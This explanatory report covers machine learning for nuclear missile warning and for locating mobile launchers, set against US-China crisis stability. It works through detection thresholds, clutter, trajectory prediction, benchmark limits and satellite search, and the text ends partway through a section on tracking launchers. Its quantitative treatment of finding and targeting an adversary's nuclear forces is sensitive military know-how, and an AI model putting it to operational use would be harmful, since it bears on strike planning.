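# AI in Nuclear Early Warning and Surveillance, and Why the United States and China Each Expect the Other to Adopt It

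## Nuclear warning, retaliation and crisis stability

Early warning systems use satellites, radars and command centers to detect missile attacks and report them to leaders. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building its own. Nuclear-armed states also search for each other's nuclear forces, since an opponent that can find a missile launcher may be able to destroy it. Both tasks involve picking a few important signals out of enormous amounts of sensor data. Machine learning software, which learns patterns from example data instead of following hand-written rules, is well suited to this work. The United States and China each have reason to think that the other will use it. Most operational details are secret, so outsiders rely on official statements, budget papers, released military manuals and satellite photographs, and infer much of the rest.

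### From launch to decision

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, describes minute by minute how the United States would handle a Russian missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for the first four to seven minutes, then coasts through space toward its target. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the hot exhaust plume while the engines burn, and in Blair's sequence they do so about one minute after launch. The satellites send the data straight to several command centers, including those of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organization that watches for attack on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the duty teams must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten the continent.

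If confidence is medium or high, the operators bring in the president and whichever advisers they can reach in time. At about minute nine, the commander of STRATCOM describes the threat and the options for responding, including how many civilians each would kill. The ground radars cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they pick them up only in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15. The warning teams can then confirm the attack and refine the predicted impact points. The president has until about minute 17 to decide. The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity against secret codes and transmits the order, crews authenticate it, and land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

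Missile flight time determines this schedule. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. The president makes the decision alone, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. In Blair's timeline, a missile with a 15-minute flight would arrive before the president had decided, so every step would have to be shorter in a submarine attack.

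The Pentagon describes a similar Chinese system. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) relays the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably corroborate the alert. In both countries, these sensors are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces.

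### Why two kinds of sensor

Warning sensors pick up many things that are not attacks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom of information law. The manual divides warning into three steps. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction of flight, whether the event threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centers. Software that excels at detection may still be poor at the judgment that follows, because deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context, as *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out.

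The United States looks for dual phenomenology to guard against error. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official definition as "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Glare that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor returns no radar echo, and orbiting debris that confuses a radar has no burning engine for the infrared sensor to detect.

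Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two types of sensor gave a convincing false warning of attack on one day in a thousand. If the causes were unrelated, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. But a fault in a computer that handles both data streams, or an intruder who feeds false signals into both, could produce matching errors at the same time. A second satellite viewing from another angle helps locate a missile, but it has the same infrared-sensing weaknesses as the first.

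Confirmation also takes time. On Blair's schedule, the radar evidence begins to arrive when the president is already hearing the response options. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would escape detection by both kinds of sensor for their entire flight.

### Retaliation and the pressure to fire early

Nuclear deterrence depends on a would-be attacker expecting unacceptable punishment. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks try to remove that ability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. These attacks can also use conventional weapons. An accurate conventional missile can wreck a mobile launcher (the truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile) if the attacker knows where it is.

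A government that fears a counterforce attack can hide its weapons, harden their shelters or build more of them. It can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Documents published by the National Security Archive indicate that US officials recognized this possibility by the late 1950s and early 1960s. The first missile-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, and infrared satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) dates the formal US posture, which it calls launch under attack, to 1979, when planners worried that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy US missiles in their silos.

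Falcone and colleagues reduce the leader's problem to four outcomes, depending on whether the warning is real and whether the leader launches. Failing to respond to a real attack would be a disaster, and so would firing missiles that nobody can recall in response to a false warning. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, *L* the harm of waiting if it is real, and *F* the harm of launching if it is false. Launching does less expected harm only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). Forces that can survive an attack reduce *L*, which raises this threshold.

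If most of the force would survive an attack, *L*, the loss from waiting, is small. If *F*, the harm of a mistaken launch, is 99 times as large as *L*, launching makes sense only when the leader is more than 99 percent certain that an attack is under way. If waiting would mean losing the entire force, and the leader considers that loss as bad as a mistaken launch, the threshold falls to 50 percent. No government has said that it reasons this way, but whatever the exact numbers, a state that doubts its missiles would survive has reason to launch them on weaker evidence.

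In a confrontation, the same doubt can push a government further, toward striking before any warning arrives. Its opponent can anticipate this and may then see a reason to strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war remains possible in a stable situation, but only as a deliberate choice.

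Specialists disagree about how dangerous the option of prompt launch is. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles survive a first strike, and propose letting the president order a delayed response that can still be cancelled. Defenders of the present posture, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarizes, answer that the president can already wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That answer is persuasive in peacetime but weaker during a war between nuclear powers, when an attack would seem plausible before any sensor reported one.

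### Why survival worries Beijing more

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all Russian or American. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that the US military has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads and deploys about 1,770 of them (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

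*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The estimate assumes that China has made warheads for many new missile silos, although commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading of missiles into them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from the launchers, but that up to 34 may be with operational forces. The Pentagon expects the total to pass 1,000 by 2030, which Korda finds increasingly plausible.

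Losing the same share of warheads would leave China with far fewer than the United States. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of each stockpile would leave the United States with 185 of its 3,700 warheads and China with 31 of its 620. A real attack would not destroy equal shares of the two forces, and the difference in basing probably widens the gap. The United States can count on submarines at sea, but China's have been less dependable for retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) judged that they could not hit the continental United States from their operating areas, though China has been refitting them with a longer-range missile. Warheads stored in mountain depots could not be launched within half an hour, so China would have to bring warheads and missiles together during a crisis, when US surveillance would be most intense.

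China has responded with about 350 new missile silos, more mobile launchers and better warning. The Pentagon sees this as a move toward what it calls an early warning counterstrike, which it considers similar to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. The Chinese report did not specify whether the unit had a nuclear or conventional role, and Kristensen and colleagues do not regard such evidence as proof of a formal change in posture. China might only want the ability to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, and its declared policy is still never to use nuclear weapons first.

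Kristensen and colleagues argue that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. Whether Chinese leaders consider that enough depends partly on how well an opponent could find the launchers once they came out to fire. Concern about the force's survival also doesn't fully explain the buildup. In an essay that Semafor reported on in May 2026, Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, attributes the buildup largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting US assertiveness.

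### Machine learning and its two kinds of error

Computers have processed warning data for decades, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. A rule might raise an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a given brightness and moves in a given way. In machine learning, programmers instead supply examples, called training data, such as thousands of infrared recordings, each labeled "missile launch" or "not a launch". The software adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and engineers then test it on recordings it has not processed before. The result is a classifier, a program that assigns an observation to a category.

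A classifier can miss a real launch by labeling it harmless, or cause a false alarm of an attack by labeling something harmless as a launch. Most classifiers produce a score, and people choose the threshold above which it counts as a launch. Lowering the threshold catches more real launches but also produces more false alarms. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once because it separates launches from everything else more cleanly, but people still have to set the threshold.

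The STRATCOM manual describes the same compromise for warning as a whole, in which the balance between performing the task and issuing mistaken reports can be adjusted but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The balance also differs by mission. Hayes explains that commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war prefer a fast report and accept more false ones, because their troops have little time to take cover. For a nuclear attack on North America, the manual requires warning that is both timely and unambiguous, with little room for error.

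Machine learning is difficult to apply to nuclear warning because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Falcone and colleagues note that even ordinary missile launches are infrequent, so developers will have to supplement the training data with simulations. Those simulations will depend on intelligence about foreign missiles, and errors in that intelligence can carry over into the classifier.

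### Warning, locating and launching

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons often confuses three uses. Software used for warning helps detect an attack that is under way and tell it from a false alarm. Software used for locating searches for an opponent's mobile launchers, submarines and other nuclear forces, usually long before any fighting. Software used for launching would take part in the decision to use nuclear weapons or launch them without a human order.

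AI's role in launch decisions attracts the most attention, and governments have come closest to agreement on it. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many NC3 systems now, but that outside observers assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, rather than for launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. Secrecy around NC3 makes that assumption hard to check.

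The open questions between Washington and Beijing are therefore mainly about using AI to warn of attacks and to locate nuclear forces. Neither use requires giving a machine the authority to fire, but both affect what a leader believes when deciding whether to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who has written widely on military AI, accepts that better warning could be stabilizing in some circumstances. But he considers the continuous tracking of another state's nuclear forces especially destabilizing, because a government that believes its launchers and submarines can be found loses confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentive to strike first grows.

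## Detecting a missile launch with machine learning

To turn infrared images into a missile warning, software removes the background from each image, picks out bright points, links them into a track, classifies the object that made the track and predicts where it will land. On new satellites in low orbit, an onboard processor turns raw images into two-dimensional tracks, and computers on the ground combine tracks from several satellites into three-dimensional ones, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Programmers can write rules for every stage of this process, and militaries have used rule-based software in nuclear operations for decades, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Machine learning is useful for warning only where it does better than those rules.

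### From infrared image to bright point

An infrared sensor contains a grid of detectors, one for each pixel, which convert heat radiation into electrical signals. Many warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where they can watch the same region continuously. If a square sensor with 4 million pixels covered the whole visible face of Earth, each pixel would span more than five kilometers at the center of the image. A rocket plume would appear as a point of light blurred over a few pixels, with no shape or texture to identify it.

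Conventional methods of removing the background assume that it is smooth or repetitive. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a two-part survey of more than 1,000 papers, describes two main families of methods. Filters estimate each pixel's background value from its neighbors, in a window 3 to 15 pixels wide, and subtract the estimate. Decomposition methods split the whole image into a repetitive background and a few exceptions. Neither approach needs training examples, but both work poorly where the background changes abruptly. For example, part of a sunlit cloud's edge can remain after the subtraction and resemble a target.

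A neural network is a machine learning model that passes data through many layers of adjustable calculations. After training on labeled scenes, it can recognize patterns such as cloud edges and coastlines instead of applying one formula to every background. In the second part of their survey, Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that such networks have surpassed the older methods. But many networks condense the image from layer to layer, which can erase a target only a few pixels wide, and unfamiliar backgrounds can cause unexpected errors. Bouwmans and colleagues find that no algorithm handles all the main difficulties at once, partly because researchers lack a single large, realistic dataset. They also estimate that at least 70 percent of the publications come from laboratories in China. Much of this work concerns ships, vehicles and aircraft, so it is evidence of expertise but not of what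 China's warning system uses.

Once the background is gone, the simplest detector flags every pixel that exceeds a threshold. For a hypothetical satellite sensor with 4 million pixels that takes 10 images a second, this means 4,000,000 × 10 × 86,400 pixel tests a day, or about 3.5 trillion. To hold false detections to one a day, the chance of a false detection in each test must be about 1 in 3.5 trillion. If the remaining noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and is independent from pixel to pixel and from image to image, this requires a threshold near 7.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the noise varies).

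Such a high threshold would miss faint targets. The software could instead use a threshold of 4 standard deviations and require the same pixel to exceed it in three successive images. Gaussian noise exceeds this lower threshold about once in 32,000 tests, which would put roughly 127 false points in every image. The chance of this happening three times in a row at one pixel is that probability cubed, or about 1 in 31 trillion, so the sensor would produce only about 0.1 false detections a day. It would also detect more real targets. A target with an average strength of 5.5 standard deviations has an 81 percent chance of exceeding the lower threshold in all three images, but only a 13 percent chance of exceeding the higher threshold in any of them.

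Sensor noise is hardly an obstacle to detecting the largest missiles. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models the plume of an intercontinental missile observed from geostationary orbit and finds a signal about 780,000 times as strong as the noise. The same model gives a ratio of only 7.8 for the hot airframe of an SR-71, a supersonic spy plane. A simple threshold would therefore detect a large rocket on a clear day. Machine learning is more useful for detecting dimmer objects and for distinguishing rockets from other bright sources.

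### Why clutter is harder than noise

The three-image rule works so well because the example assumes that noise is independent from one image to the next. Clutter (real features of the scene that resemble targets) is not independent in this way, because a sunlit cloud edge or a wildfire that triggers the detector in one image will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

Suppose, again for illustration, that clutter pushes one pixel in a million over the threshold, or four in each image. If these false detections were independent from one image to the next, three in a row at the same pixel would occur somewhere in the image about once in 800 years. If instead 90 percent of them persist from each image to the next, about three of the four will complete a run of three. The sensor would then record some 2.8 million such runs a day, mostly repeats from the same few sources. Requiring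 ten successive detections would still leave between one and two false runs per image on average.

Conventional software can handle the easy cases, such as ignoring an industrial flare at a known location, calculating where sunlight will glint off water, and rejecting a point that drifts no faster than a cloud. A learned classifier may help with the harder cases because it can weigh brightness, flicker and movement together in combinations that nobody has written a rule for. The defense news site C4ISRNET reported that US personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents each month, and that the contractor Northrop Grumman was training software on real data to mark probable false tracks for a human operator to check. More sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, according to a company official, so upgrading sensors can increase the need for better classification.

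A classifier that rejects persistent clutter can also reject a real missile with similar features, such as a faint one rising behind thin cloud. Having the software mark doubtful tracks instead of deleting them can reduce that risk, but it gives operators more work. Detection is also harder from low orbit, which GAO attributes to the satellites' speed relative to the ground. Stationary clutter moves through their images too, so movement alone is a weaker clue that something is flying.

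### From bright point to predicted target

Conventional software links points into a track by predicting where an object should appear next, searching a small area around that position and correcting its estimate with whatever it finds. A larger search area lets in more false detections. In the Gaussian example, if the second and third detections could each fall on the previous detection's pixel or any of its eight neighbors, the number of possible three-image paths would rise 81-fold, and false detections would rise from 0.1 to about nine a day.

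Neural networks can instead process several images together and accumulate a signal that is too weak to detect in any one of them. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) tests this approach on very faint moving targets, both infrared objects and space debris. Some of its test data uses Gaussian white noise as clutter, but persistent clutter makes the real task difficult. A network can also break a track or merge two objects if the satellite shakes or a target accelerates in ways not included in the training examples.

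A single satellite measures only the direction to an object, so two or more must observe it to fix its position. *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry Vehicles*, a master's thesis (López García, 2026), gives typical angular errors of 15 to 60 millionths of a radian, which correspond to roughly 0.5 to 2 kilometers from geostationary orbit. A rocket moving at two kilometers a second travels only 200 meters in a tenth of a second, so the difference between two successive position fixes is mostly error. The software must combine many measurements to get a usable estimate of speed, and even more to get one of acceleration.

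Classification means working out what kind of rocket made the track. Conventional software compares the rocket's speed, direction, acceleration and burn time with stored profiles. López García tested a simple form of machine learning on simulated launches of ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and space rockets. The method compares a new launch with labeled examples at the same altitude and assigns it the most common class among the 25 most similar. López García used 60 percent of the simulated trajectories as labeled examples and tested the method on 1,000 of the others.

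When the classifier used only speed and angle, measured without error, its accuracy fell as the rockets approached an altitude of 100 kilometers, where the three classes overlap. López García then added acceleration and combined the evidence from the whole ascent. The success rate reached 100 percent at several altitudes, and the only remaining confusion was between ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Simulated sensor error lowered accuracy, especially early in the flight, when few measurements were available. The classifier therefore needs time to become accurate, and a warning system has little time. Every test object was a rocket of a known class, so the results don't measure how often the method would mistake a fire or a cloud for a missile.

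Researchers have applied neural networks to related tasks for many years. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, Resch trained one on how simulated infrared signatures changed over several seconds. It identified the warhead among missile parts and debris in 97 percent of 90 randomly chosen scenarios.

The last step is to predict where the missile will land. After its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows a path set almost entirely by gravity, so the software can calculate the impact point from the missile's position and velocity. Small errors in those inputs can change the result greatly. In a simple model of a round Earth without air or rotation, an error of one meter per second in the missile's speed when its engines stop moves the predicted impact point of a 10,000-kilometer missile by about six kilometers. An error of 20 meters per second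 could shift the prediction from a missile field to a city more than 100 kilometers away. This is one reason warning centers refine their predictions with radar data later in the flight.

While the engines are still burning, the calculation also depends on how much longer they will burn and how the missile will steer. Conventional software uses typical values for each missile type, so if it misidentifies the type, it predicts the wrong path. *Trajectory Prediction Algorithm of Missile Based on Physics-Augmented Deep Learning*, a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology, combines a physical model of powered flight with a neural network that captures some of what the model leaves out. This should be safer than using a network alone because the physical model limits how implausible the predictions can be. It may still fail if the engines shut down early or the missile steers in an unfamiliar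 way.

### Published detection results

Published test scores for small-target detection look high, but they depend heavily on the images used. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 recent neural networks under the same conditions and tested each on three public image collections. These collections are small by machine-learning standards. IRSTD-1K has 1,001 images, SIRST has 427 and NUDT-SIRST has 1,327, according to *DGNet* (2026).

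One of the 14 networks, MSHNet, trained on images from IRSTD-1K. It detected 93.3 percent of the targets in that collection's test images and falsely marked 11.5 pixels per million. It did about as well on SIRST, with 95.4 percent and 11.9 false pixels per million, but on NUDT-SIRST detection fell to 77.1 percent and false pixels rose to 65.6 per million. Performance dropped because much of what the network had learned was specific to one collection, not because the NUDT-SIRST images are unusually difficult. Under a slightly more lenient rule for counting matches, a version of MSHNet trained on NUDT-SIRST detected 98 percent of the targets in that collection, compared with 84 percent for the version trained on IRSTD-1K.

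A rate of 11.5 false pixels per million would also be far too high for warning if nothing else filtered the results. The illustrative 4-million-pixel sensor takes 10 images a second, and each would contain about 46 false pixels, whereas the earlier calculation aimed for one false detection a day. The comparison is rough, because one false object can cover several pixels and the tracking stage would discard many of them. But it shows that much work remains after a network achieves a good benchmark score.

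The targets also differ from missile plumes. According to *It's Not the Target, It's the Background* (2025), 82 percent of the targets in IRSTD-1K cover more than 10 pixels, and some cover more than 100. *MWIRSTD* (2024) points out that many other datasets consist of artificial targets pasted onto recorded backgrounds, and that these images lack the complexity of real scenes.

An older study comes closer to missile warning. Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023), in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*, found no suitable public data, so they used a US Air Force simulator to produce images as seen from geostationary orbit. Their benchmark contained 161,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels, each with one point-like target, split into training and test sets. Nine of the ten networks they tried trained successfully. These detected 82 to 84 percent of the targets,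 with 0.02 to 0.17 false detections per image.

The networks detected faint targets much less often than the averages suggest. Stumpp and colleagues calculated the ratio of each target's peak strength to the variation in the surrounding noise and clutter. The networks detected nearly every target when this ratio was above 10, but detection fell rapidly toward zero when it was below 5. Choosing a network also involved a trade-off between missed targets and false detections. Switching from one of the better-balanced networks to the most sensitive one would have raised detection by about 2 percent but more than quadrupled the false detections, which Stumpp and colleagues judged unacceptable.

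Even the lowest false detection rate in the study, 0.02 per small image, would produce about five false detections per image on the 4-million-pixel sensor. But Stumpp and colleagues deliberately filled the benchmark with difficult targets, and their networks examined one image at a time. An operational system would link detections over time and compare data from different satellites. It would also have to run for months without an attack, as seasons change and equipment ages, which none of these tests covers. The published record therefore supports only the claim that networks can beat older methods at finding small objects in familiar kinds of images. Governments may have much better results on classified data, but outsiders cannot check them.

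### Training without a real attack

Some real data are available for training because warning satellites record test flights, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. Governments also arrange observations for research. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Research Sat Tracks Minuteman Booster* describes how a US research satellite recorded a modified Minuteman II booster launched from California, to help researchers distinguish the exhaust plume from the rocket body. A classifier can learn from these recordings to recognize a single launch of a known missile, but none of them shows a large nuclear attack, with many missiles rising at once while damaged or jammed sensors deliver incomplete data.

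Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the simulations that fill this gap to model the rocket combustion of new or seldom-tested missiles. They add that there is little data on failures of early warning systems, so developers would have to simulate those carefully too. A good simulator can produce hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, including situations too dangerous to stage.

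However, testing on simulated images won't reveal the simulator's errors if the training images came from the same simulator. If the simulator made a new missile's plume twice as bright as the real one, for example, a network could score almost perfectly in testing and then miss the actual missile. Only independent observations could expose the error, and a state that conceals its missile tests is unlikely to provide them.

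A classifier with three categories will normally assign a missile type missing from its training data to one of the three, and it may give that poor match a high score. Hruby and Miller call abrupt breakdowns outside the training conditions "brittle failure". Horowitz uses a launch-detection algorithm trained on insufficient data as an example of a system in which overconfidence could have very serious consequences.

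Developers can add new missiles to the training data as intelligence about them arrives, as Northrop Grumman planned to do. They can also include a category for unknown objects, so that the software reports a poor match instead of choosing a known type. That requires another threshold, because the software is of little use to operators if it labels too many objects unknown, but still forces unfamiliar objects into known categories if it labels too few.

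Rule-based software also performs poorly in novel situations, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, but engineers can read a rule and work out in advance where it will fail. With a neural network, they usually have to find the weak points by testing, and they can only test for conditions somebody has thought of. A sensible design would run both and alert the operators when their results differ, although two programs trained or written from the same intelligence could still make the same mistake.

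### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic warheads are at least as fast over long distances, so speed alone does not explain why hypersonic weapons are hard to track. A hypersonic glider rises on a rocket, separates from it and glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can maneuver. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket's launch as they would any other, but tracking the weapon becomes difficult once the rocket's engine stops.

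At that point, a ballistic warhead's path is largely fixed, so warning systems can tolerate gaps in observation, but a glider can still change course. A US officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experimental IR Satellite Heads to GEO to Advance Hypersonic Missile Warning* said that current systems largely rely on a ballistic trajectory with a predicted impact point. Sensors must also track a glider by the heat of its surface, which is dimmer than a rocket plume.

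Gliders spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere, which delays detection by ground radar. Because of Earth's curvature, a ground radar can detect a warhead 1,000 kilometers up from about 3,400 kilometers away, but it cannot detect a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometers until the glider is within about 800 kilometers. At five kilometers a second, the glider would cover that distance in less than three minutes. Warning centers use a second kind of sensor to confirm detections and guard against error, but that confirmation could come too late to help.

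Satellites in low orbit can fill part of the gap because they are much closer. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* calculates that the signal would be 900 times stronger than in geostationary orbit. But each satellite can observe a given area for only about 10 minutes at a time, according to GAO, and matching the coverage of four geostationary satellites would take 72 in low orbit. Software must pass the track from one satellite to the next without losing a dim, turning object or confusing it with another. This looks like a more promising task for machine learning than detecting a large rocket's launch, which simpler methods already do well.

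Predicting the glider's target is harder to automate. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) trains a neural network on 80 percent of its simulated flight data and tests it on the rest. A good score shows that the network can predict maneuvers like those in the simulation, but a real glider could maneuver differently. If it has 2,000 kilometers left to fly and can still turn 20 degrees to either side, its possible impact points are spread over nearly 1,400 kilometers. Software can rank the targets in that area by likelihood but cannot rule out most of them from the track so far, so a leader's warning may include both military bases and cities until late in the flight.

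## Searching for mobile missiles and submarines

Early warning satellites detect missiles by their bright rocket plumes. A launcher that has not fired is much harder to find, because it resembles many other large trucks and can hide in a tunnel. To find mobile launchers, a state therefore has to combine photographs, radar images, intercepted signals and drone video. Even with machine learning to sort this material, an attacker would have to tell launchers from similar vehicles, track them and hit them before they moved again. Submarines pose the same problems, and seawater blocks most sensors.

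### Sensors for finding launchers

Satellite cameras produce the most recognizable pictures, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions hold about 30 percent of the time over land. Using a year of hourly weather data for four US submarine and bomber bases, they found that cameras could have observed all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

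Radar satellites work at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion causes in the echo, so it cannot detect a launcher that has stopped. Detecting this change from orbit is difficult because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has nevertheless detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometers per hour.

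Constant radar coverage used to be too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The satellites could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimeters.

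A hundred small satellites would scan about as much ground as one large one. They would cost $500 million to $1 billion, while another large one would have cost about $1 billion. The price per square kilometer scanned has therefore fallen much less than the price per satellite, but a hundred satellites pass over a given road far more often than one does.

Groups of satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by comparing how its signal reaches each of them. Most countries keep missile crews and warhead crews apart for safety, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that the warhead crews and guards add communications that an opponent can monitor. A later study from the same institute, Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), adds hacked phones and security cameras, facial recognition and drone video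 as ways to find missiles. Drones can watch one place for hours, but they cannot fly over another state's territory in peacetime, and air defenses could shoot them down in a war.

### From images to a list of candidates

Image-classification software divides a picture into tiles and scores each one by how closely it resembles a launcher. Suppose a search covers one million tiles of one square kilometer each, about a tenth of China's area. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them produces 1,000 false alarms. If the area contains 50 launchers and the classifier finds 45, about 4 percent of the flagged tiles contain a launcher.

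Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that even a 0.01 percent error rate in identifying vehicles could produce about 100 false targets for every real launcher. These figures imply about a million other vehicles for each launcher.

Operators can shorten the list by cueing a second sensor, which means using the first sensor's detections to aim a more detailed one. A single radar satellite might do both jobs, scanning a whole region coarsely and then steering its beam to take sharper images of the flagged places. If the second look rejects 99 percent of the false candidates and keeps 90 percent of the real ones, about 10 false candidates and 40 launchers remain. About 80 percent of the candidates on the list are now real launchers, but the first search missed five launchers and the second look wrongly rejected about five more.

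As with warning sensors, a second look helps less if both sensors make the same error, such as mistaking a tanker truck for a launcher of the same length and shape. Checking also takes time. At 30 seconds per candidate, one sensor would need almost nine hours to check the original list, and 50 sensors would need about 10 minutes.

Change detection also reduces the number of candidates. Software aligns two images of the same place, taken at different times, and marks what differs, such as fresh tire tracks or an empty parking space. This leaves out permanent buildings but still marks changes caused by snow, shadows and ordinary traffic.

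The method is most useful at bases that analysts have already located. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes North Korean missile bases as small, often in narrow dead-end valleys, with underground shelters for the launchers. Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a shelter, but software can compare successive images of its entrance. Signs that a launcher has left would narrow the search from the whole country to the area it could have reached.

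### Published tests

The best-known public test looked for fixed missile sites, which are easier to find than mobile launchers. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid Broad Area Search and Detection of Chinese Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, trained neural networks to recognize air defense sites, using fewer than 100 Chinese examples. They ran the best network on nearly 20 million image tiles covering almost 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. Software grouped the network's roughly 9,300 detections into about 2,100 candidate locations, which four people with no image analysis experience reviewed in an average of 42 minutes. A conventional visual search of the same area would have taken about 81 times as long for nearly the same accuracy.

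The software saved people a lot of time, but they still had to reject most of the candidates. An air defense site is also much easier to find than a single truck, because it has a distinctive layout that covers a large area and stays in place between images.

A US Air Force experiment, which Defense One reported in 2021, showed that such software can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Developers trained a target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent.

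Developers also have far more pictures of ordinary trucks than of missile launchers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) warns that a classifier trained on such lopsided data can improve its accuracy by rarely reporting a launcher. In the example above, a program that never reported one would be right about 99.995 percent of the tiles. Developers can penalize missed launchers more heavily or add artificial images, but those images may lead the software to mistake other vehicles for launchers.

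Several of these limits have eased since the tests. Developers can now take large networks already trained on general images and adapt them to recognize a rare object from relatively few examples. Satellites also supply more images. Fetter and Sankaran report that the company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites photograph a given target six times a day on average, and that the company plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. The 25 percent score is therefore a poor guide to what the best software can do today. But governments do not publish how well their software finds real launchers, and better software cannot provide pictures of camouflage that an opponent is holding back for a war.

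### Following a launcher and hitting it

A launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour covers 20 kilometers in half an hour. If terrain does not confine it, it can then be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. After 10 minutes the circle covers only about 140 square kilometers, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Terrain can narrow the search a great deal. On a single road without junctions, a half-hour delay leaves 40 kilometers of road to search.

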